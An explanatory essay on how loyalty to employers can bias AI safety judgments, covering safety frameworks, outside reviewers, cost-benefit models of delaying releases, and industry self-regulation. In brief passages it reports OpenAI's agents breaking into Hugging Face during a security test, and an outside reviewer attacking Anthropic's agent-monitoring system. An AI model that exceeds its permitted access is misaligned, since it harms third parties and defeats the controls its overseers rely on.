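# Organisational loyalty and the public interest in AI safety work

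## Who does AI safety work and whose interests it can serve

AI safety is the work of finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence systems. Most of the people who judge whether a system is safe work for the company that built it, or for organisations that need such a company's money or permission to do their job. One reason is that the builders know the system best and control access to it. But a cautious decision can cost the company a lot of money, so it matters whether the people giving the advice favour their employer or everyone else the decision affects.

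The central employers in AI safety work are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Industry bodies, outside reviewers and government agencies also work on AI safety, and people move between all of these organisations.

### Safety teams

A safety team is made up of employees whose job is to find, measure and reduce the dangers of their company's models. The team works from a safety framework, which is the company's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

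OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of the public; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. In most of these, OpenAI distinguishes three tiers of capability. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to make a known threat. Staff cannot safely test this directly, so they give the model substitute tasks and treat a score above a preset level as a sign that it may have reached that tier. OpenAI acknowledges that such a score is not conclusive. Staff also consider what experts found when they tried to misuse the model, and the company then reaches what it calls "a holistic judgment". The outcome therefore depends a good deal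 on how particular people interpret ambiguous evidence.

Safety work continues after a model has been tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safety measures for each stage of a model's development and use, including isolated computer environments during research, monitoring while employees use the model, and protection against misuse after its public release.

Safety staff also write reports that inform decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and Safeguards Reports, which cover the design of the protections and whether they work. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both and recommends whether to release the model. Executives then make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they may reject the group's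 recommendation, and a board committee oversees what they do. OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). One employee, David Robinson, led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting that autumn, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

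Anthropic's procedure is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In both companies, safety staff advise the people who decide, and can influence them through what they measure, how they word their findings and whether they object.

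A safety team's place in a company can change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety, so one executive now answers for both the research and the checks on it (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

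### Industry bodies, outside reviewers and governments

An industry body is an organisation that competing companies fund and govern to pursue shared aims. The Frontier Model Forum is one, and OpenAI names it among the sources of advice for its risk assessments.

Outside reviewers test a company's models or check its safety claims without being its employees. Until recently they mostly worked remotely, through an external connection to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which reviewers work inside the company with access much like an employee's. METR, an evaluation organisation, was the first to try it. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

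OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot that began in November with four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive to NPR's reporter (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that reviewers generally come in because a company agrees to have them or pays them, and that the company controls the terms either way.

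Governments test models too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Unlike reviewers, governments can also make rules. California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier AI, and GovAI describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for them. That could mean that the companies worked out sensible rules first, or that they set the terms of their own regulation. Some newer rules don't rely on the company's word alone. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year.

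### How people move among them

Paul Christiano has worked for nearly all of these organisations. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He then founded a research non-profit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He remains a government adviser, and the Foundation states that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the move was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

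Others have made one of these moves. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before joining the UK government's institute, as Irving recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. In June, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, as its president (CAIS, 2026). Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, became a national security adviser to OpenAI in November.

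Staff also move between rivals. Several people had left OpenAI for Anthropic by July 2026, according to Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* describes a hire in the opposite direction. Lilian Weng ran safety systems at OpenAI until 2024 and later co-founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. She is reportedly returning to OpenAI, this time to work on AI that helps improve its own successors, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

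This movement between employers brings technical knowledge to places that could not easily develop it themselves, especially government. It also means that a reviewer may be judging the work of former colleagues or a possible next employer. People who leave a company may keep the friendships and outlook they shared with colleagues there. Someone who changes firms every two years may have little loyalty to any of them but strong loyalty to the people who do this work.

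### Loyalty, corruption and obedience

Organisational loyalty is an attachment to an employer or group that inclines a person to favour its interests. It can come from pay, friendship or belief in the organisation's mission. Pay is the easiest source to see. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. From the public's point of view, however, belief in the mission may be the stronger tie, because people who think the world will be safer if their own company wins have an unselfish reason to take its side.

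Loyalty is different from corruption and obedience, though all three can lead an analyst to certify that a model is ready for release. A corrupt analyst thinks the model is unsafe but signs in return for a bonus. An obedient analyst also thinks it is unsafe but signs because a manager gave the order. A loyal analyst signs in good faith, having come to see the question from the company's side. A rule against bribery does not prevent this, and a right to refuse orders does not help because the loyal analyst does not want to refuse.

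A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to judge fairly competes with something they stand to gain or lose, whether or not they give way to it. In safety teams, this can mean pressure to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this pressure as a structural problem of companies that assess themselves. Anthropic does not allow its outside reviewers to have a financial interest in the company, or to be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The employees who draft its Risk Reports would not meet these criteria, since Anthropic pays them, but no company could apply such criteria to its own staff.

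### What counts as the public interest

The public interest means the interests of everyone who bears the risks or gains the benefits of AI, including employees, shareholders and people waiting for an unreleased system. If a model would help doctors, a month's delay deprives them and their patients of a month's help, and that loss counts just as an accident would. Caution also uses resources even when it doesn't delay a release. In the article on OpenAI's safety rules, Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring of its models requires about 20 per cent extra computing.

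So the most cautious choice does not necessarily serve the public. Anthropic adopts much the same standard when it promises to try to make the benefits of its models outweigh their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large". Any company would find this standard hard to apply to itself, because most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people and never appear in the company's accounts.

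### An invented example: one delayed release

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a model ready and its safety team asks for another month of testing and repairs. The delay would cost $200 million, including compensation for waiting customers, and for simplicity the company bears all of it. The extra month would lower the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm by one percentage point. If the accident happened, the company would bear 5 per cent of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

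| | The public as a whole | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower risk | 1% of $100 billion = $1 billion | 5% of $1 billion = $50 million |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Result of delaying | Gain of $800 million | Loss of $150 million |

An analyst who weighs everybody's interests advises delay. A loyal analyst, just as skilled and working from the same figures, advises release.

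Let C be the cost of the delay, H the harm, d the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of H, and s the company's share of the harm. The public gains from the delay if dH > C, but the company gains only if sdH > C. Since s cannot be more than 1, any delay that benefits the company also benefits the public. Both favour delay when C is less than sdH and release when C is greater than dH. Their interests conflict when C is between those two values, which in the example means between $50 million and $1 billion.

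A larger s narrows that range. With the same figures, the company would want the delay if it bore more than 20 per cent of the harm. Laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause raise its share, but only up to a point, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The result also depends on the simplifying assumption about C. If a delay cost the company little and its users a lot, while an accident would mostly hurt the company itself, a loyal analyst could be too cautious for the public's good.

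The safety team has to estimate d from the kind of evidence that OpenAI's tests produce. If the analyst puts d at a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, the value of the lower risk drops to $100 million, and release looks right for everyone. Loyalty can bias this estimate, and the bias is very hard to tell from an ordinary technical disagreement. An analyst can defend a low figure by pointing to competition, since one company's delay does little to prevent the harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. That argument may well be correct in a given case, but it is also what a loyal person would most like to believe. Anthropic's policy allows this kind of reasoning, but the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the Risk Report when such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

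Some people would rely on companies' own staff and industry bodies for AI safety work, arguing that these insiders understand the systems best and have their own reasons to prevent a disaster. Others distrust the insiders and expect capture, in which a body with a duty to the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. Still others would have outsiders check the insiders' work, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that those outsiders need access to the models and the developers' permission.

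## The case for relying on companies' own staff and industry bodies

People who would rely on insiders argue that AI companies' staff know the most about the models, can act before anyone else, and have their own reasons to prevent a disaster, particularly if rival companies bind themselves to the same rules. This argument does not require the companies to be selfless. Much of it comes from the companies' own documents, and they have an obvious stake in it, but the arguments may still be good.

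### Knowledge, speed and influence

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they promised in a joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, to use their "technical and operational expertise" for the benefit of everyone working on AI. President Donald Trump made the case for expertise more bluntly in September 2026, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for somebody to come and get into the models because "They're very complex", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

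OpenAI accepts that this expertise has gaps. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, its June 2026 proposals for federal rules, lists things that only the US government has, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A chemist at an AI company may be able to tell whether a model's instructions would work, but may not know which groups are trying to follow such instructions.

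Employees can also study models that nobody outside has seen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which outsiders could not have produced. In the example of the delayed release, the safety team had to estimate how much a month's extra work would reduce the chance of an accident. People who can test the unfinished model are in the best position to make that estimate, even if loyalty to the company might later bias it.

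Companies can also act quickly. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. To order the same delay, a legislature would have had to learn about the model, agree that its security was inadequate and pass a law. Congress is far from passing such a law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had helped make the House's own report on AI policy obsolete, according to Duball.

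On this view, company rules stand in for law until legislation is passed. In July 2023, companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including a promise to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). More than three years later, Congress is still at an impasse.

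Safety staff can also influence a decision before anyone outside the company knows about it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they draft the reports that executives read before a release. Someone who refuses on principle to work for such a company gives up that influence, and the company may hire someone less worried instead. But this argument only holds if executives listen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Duball, The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored its employees' cybersecurity concerns months before the break-in.

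Many insiders also believe that if careful companies hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. Amodei said after a White House meeting in September that the companies must work together "to make sure we can win" the AI race "and win safely". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. But every company in a race can think it is the careful one, and they cannot all be right. A rule that binds all of them would make it matter much less which company is right.

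### One rule for several companies

The delayed-release example shows how such a rule could help. In the original version, a month's delay cost the company $200 million and lowered the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The company would have borne only 5 per cent of the harm, which made the lower risk worth $50 million to it, so a loyal analyst advised release.

Suppose now that five companies are about to release similar models, and that each could lower its own risk by the same amount. Suppose also that $150 million of the $200 million is business that customers would take to rivals during the month. A company loses that money only if its rivals go ahead. If all five wait, each loses the remaining $50 million. (The public's cost is also $50 million per company, because business that moves from one company to another is no loss to society.)

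The companies may also suffer from each other's accidents. If one model causes a catastrophe, customers may stop trusting AI in general, and governments may restrict every company's products. Suppose each of the other four companies would bear 1 per cent of the harm.

| | One company delays alone | All five delay under one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay to each company that delays | $200 million | $50 million |
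| Value to it of its own lower risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| Value to it of its rivals' lower risk | None | 4 × $10 million = $40 million |
| Result for that company | Loss of $150 million | Gain of $40 million |

A loyal analyst at any of the five companies would now advise delay. Staff are no less loyal to their employers than before, but the rule has made delay good for the employer as well as the public.

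To put this generally, let K be the cost of the delay to each company when all of them wait, n the number of companies, and r the share of the harm that a company bears when a rival has an accident. As before, s is the company's share of the harm from its own accident, d is the reduction in risk and H is the harm. Each company gains from the rule if

[s + (n − 1)r]dH > K.

The public gains if dH > K. With these figures, the companies would accept a rule that cost each of them up to $90 million, but the public would benefit from one that cost each of them up to $1 billion. If the delay cost each company $100 million, all five would reject the rule, even though it would bring the public a net gain of $900 million per company. So rules that companies write for themselves can be much better than no rules and still be too weak.

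The result depends heavily on r, which stands for the argument from shared reputation. The US nuclear industry reasoned similarly when it set up an inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. There is some sign of the effect in AI too. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed US officials in 2026, and OpenAI later had to make significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face set off a push for new safety promises from the whole industry. But customers might move to a competitor after an accident at one company. In that case r could be zero or negative, and a company would have less reason to care how safe its rivals are. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep quiet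 about each other's problems.

Even a profitable rule needs monitoring and sanctions. Suppose four companies wait and the fifth secretly releases on time. It saves the $50 million cost of the delay and gives up $50 million worth of protection against its own accident. These cancel out, so any business it takes from the other four is profit. If it takes $150 million and has an even chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $300 million to deter it.

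There must also be few serious competitors outside the rule. Members lose by waiting if outsiders take more than $40 million of business from each of them during the month, which is only about a quarter of what a company delaying alone would lose. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement among American companies would therefore have a serious competitor outside it from the start.

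### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest arrangement between these companies, and its founders gave it modest powers. They set out to support safety research, identify good practices and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also planned a public library of tests for frontier models. Any organisation could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a "strong commitment" to safety and was willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

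The founding companies made themselves responsible for arranging the Forum's charter, governance and funding, through a working group and an executive board. An advisory board of people from various backgrounds was to help guide its strategy. In October 2023 the Forum announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, financed by the four founders and several philanthropists.

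Under the plan as Google describes it, the Forum cannot inspect a member, fine it or delay a release. It can help with problems that come from ignorance. If one company discovers that a test misses a dangerous ability, the others can stop relying on that test, and they all benefit without giving anything up. The Forum can help much less when a member knows the safe choice but finds it too expensive.

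### From a federal regulator to the companies' own authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger measure, a US organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. It would have a board of independent technical experts and oversight from the federal government, and it would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. He based the proposal on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that US brokerage firms fund and that answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

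Hassabis wrote that funding for the standards body would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella praised the plan.

The White House was considering a similar idea. Claims Journal reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies had reason to support it. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and both Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government's demands were excessive. A regular procedure would at least be predictable, and the companies would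 help set the standards. Their support could therefore come from public spirit or from a wish for lighter treatment, and it is hard to separate the two.

The White House version then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed new oversight. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the technology publication The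 Information.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. By 24 September the companies had a tentative name for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

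李 describes four planned functions. The Authority would

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former US Secretary of State, and the investor David Friedberg for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. It also discussed Sriram Krishnan, who worked on technology policy for Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who did so for Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of these people. Several of those discussed have the independence or technical skill that such a body needs, although Christiano would be helping to set standards for OpenAI while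 sitting on the board of its parent charity.

The most important questions were still open in September. The group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources. The group had not settled the rules for membership either. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be evaluated in the first round, but they might be later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch.

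One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that creating another organisation would not necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new body. But the Authority's planned functions go further than the Forum's. Common rules for reporting incidents and certifying auditors would help provide the monitoring needed in the five-company example. Without sanctions, though, the companies would be better at detecting a breach than at preventing one.

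### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader but looser agreement at the White House. The two-page document is known both as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

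In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the signatories agreed companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it does not break into other computer systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and oversees the repairs.

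This arrangement uses insiders' expertise without relying on any one group of them. If an engineer overlooks a problem out of loyalty, colleagues, an auditor and several directors could still catch it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

But the document creates no legal duties, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Zuckerberg and Huang had resisted a regulator but were willing to sign this agreement, which suggests they expected it to constrain them less. Still, Zuckerberg called it "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,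 considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

In the delayed-release example, innovation and safety conflict whenever a delay costs the company more than its share of the harm the delay prevents, although Huang told reporters that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability and regulation because, he argues, the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

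### Rivals negotiate a limit

A shared rule to control the pace of AI has to be based on something all companies can measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki suggested perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that companies agree not to go below until they have adequate safeguards.

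Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them at "a real cost to itself". Publication is better evidence of good faith than a promise would be, because OpenAI gave something up before any rival had agreed to do the same.

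Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But as Constantin points out, they did not propose a first limit, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rule.

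Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies under a cap on loss could therefore keep improving their models this way.

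In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

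The choice of measure also affects which companies a cap would slow most. A cap on perplexity would slow a company that relies on pretraining more than one that gets most of its improvements from reinforcement learning. Pachocki and Kaplan may both be arguing in good faith, but a loyal scientist would most easily see the flaws in a measure that slowed their own employer. Still, in less than two weeks two fierce rivals had published figures that companies rarely share and begun to discuss the figures' defects in public. Government officials could not have started that discussion without first obtaining the data.

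### Members who leave and the charge of a cartel

Any member can leave a voluntary agreement, and will be most tempted to leave when complying becomes expensive. FINRA's members have much less freedom to leave, because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. An AI company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models as before.

Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that leaving is embarrassing, particularly for a chief executive who signed up at the White House. Large customers or insurers could also insist that a developer use certified auditors, which would give the Standards Authority some power even without legal backing. These pressures work best against a company that leaves openly and do little about one that stays but quietly stops complying, so they cannot replace inspections.

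Competition law is another problem. The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller American companies had a similar complaint in August, when the government and the largest developers drew up a voluntary framework and kept it private.

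The five-company example shows why the accusation is serious. Each company saves $150 million under the common rule because its rivals stop competing for its customers during the month. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay releases could well count as one. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor engineering.

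Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing on how to test models and report incidents while leaving each other free to decide prices and release dates. They can also adopt limits separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. Either course is easier to defend in court, but it gives each company less assurance that its rivals will wait, and the gain in the example depends on that assurance. Supervision by a federal agency would offer firmer legal protection, as it does for FINRA. Hassabis's original proposal included this, but the three companies' plan for the Standards Authority leaves it out.

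## The case that shared norms come to serve the members

People who distrust insiders argue that a small group with a lot at stake will shape most rules in its own favour, and that its members will sincerely believe the result is good for everyone. Economists developed the part of this argument about money and organisation in the 1960s and 1970s. Legal scholars and psychologists have since tried to explain how honest people come to share an industry's outlook.

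### Why small groups out-organise the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits from the result whether or not they helped, and so has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem is least severe in a small group whose members each have a lot to gain.

In an example with invented figures, a government is choosing between a strict safety rule and a weak one. The weak rule would save each of five companies $100 million and cost the public $1 billion in extra risk. A lobbying campaign costs $20 million and raises the chance of the weak rule by 50 percentage points. The campaign is worth an expected $50 million to each company, so any one of them would pay the full $20 million even if the other four contributed nothing.

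The public stands to lose twice as much as the companies stand to gain, but that loss is spread over 340 million people, or about $3 each. An equally effective opposing campaign would be worth $1.50 to each person, which is less than the value of the time it takes to write to a legislator.

Let g be one member's gain from a policy, p the amount by which a campaign raises the policy's chance of success, and L the campaign's cost. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone if pg > L. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". The condition depends on each member's gain, so a large total gain spread thinly across many members may produce no campaign.

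Voters can overcome this disadvantage for a while if an issue gets enough attention. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives the example of US financial reform. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations took part while Congress was debating the law in 2009 and 2010. Then the agencies began writing the detailed rules. The head of one agency said its staff had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with large institutions or corporations.

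AI policy has a similar imbalance. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans said they would support independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. Olson's theory explains how such a widely shared preference can have little effect on the details of a rule.

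### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) wrote that the state is "a potential resource or threat to every industry in the society". Only the state can legally compel people to pay taxes and follow rules, and a business can profit if the state uses that power on its behalf.

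In Stigler's theory, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe it in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, businesses want four things from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. In return they offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party members. Established companies usually prefer limits on competitors to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Voters could punish politicians for these bargains, but few have reason to learn about them. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

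Stigler's evidence was much weaker than this conclusion. He found that American states in the 1930s set tighter limits on the size and weight of trucks where railway journeys were short and trucks competed most with trains. That looks like a favour to the railways, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. Stigler also studied the licensing of occupations such as dentistry and embalming, and described some of his own results as "not robust". Within a decade, the US government was deregulating airlines and trucking, which his theory did not predict. Industries had also failed to stop many new environmental rules.

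Sam Peltzman, another economist, later developed a less sweeping version in which a regulator tries to please several groups at once and none gets everything it wants. Under this version, a rule can help the public and still favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of US drug testing. The government requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which protects patients, but large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

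Stigler thought it pointless to scold regulators for serving an industry. He wrote that people would have to change who supports the regulator politically and what its officials are rewarded for if they wanted it to behave differently. The same reasoning applies to an industry body that depends on its members for money, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### How overseers adopt an industry's outlook

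James Kwak, a legal scholar, wanted to explain how regulators could serve an industry without realising it, unlike Stigler's regulators, who know what they are doing. In the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, US agencies generally adopted the policies that banks favoured. Some officials may have been hoping for jobs at banks, but Kwak finds it plausible that many sincerely believed free financial markets were good for the public. He calls the process behind such beliefs cultural capture, and describes three ways it can work.

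Shared identity leads people to favour members of their own group, even when the group means very little. In one experiment that Kwak describes, participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random.

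In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but who worked for the agency that regulated the bank. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Status is another influence. In one experiment, researchers gave stars to some participants, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other participants then offered more money to those with stars. People are also more likely to copy those they look up to, particularly on questions they find hard to judge for themselves. Bankers were wealthy and glamorous, and Nobel prize-winning economists supported some of their theories.

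Relationships matter too, because people care what those around them think. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could watch her from behind, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. A regulator who expects to meet the same lobbyist every month is in a similar position, even one who would never want the lobbyist's job.

Kwak expects all three influences to be strongest when an issue is complex, the evidence is disputed and an agency has little capacity to study it. Those conditions describe AI well, but they also make cultural capture very hard to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may have good reasons for doing so. Kwak (2016) fully accepts this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. Researchers also haven't agreed on what the term means. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture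 among regulators*, reviewed 39 works and found seven descriptions and ten proposed mechanisms.

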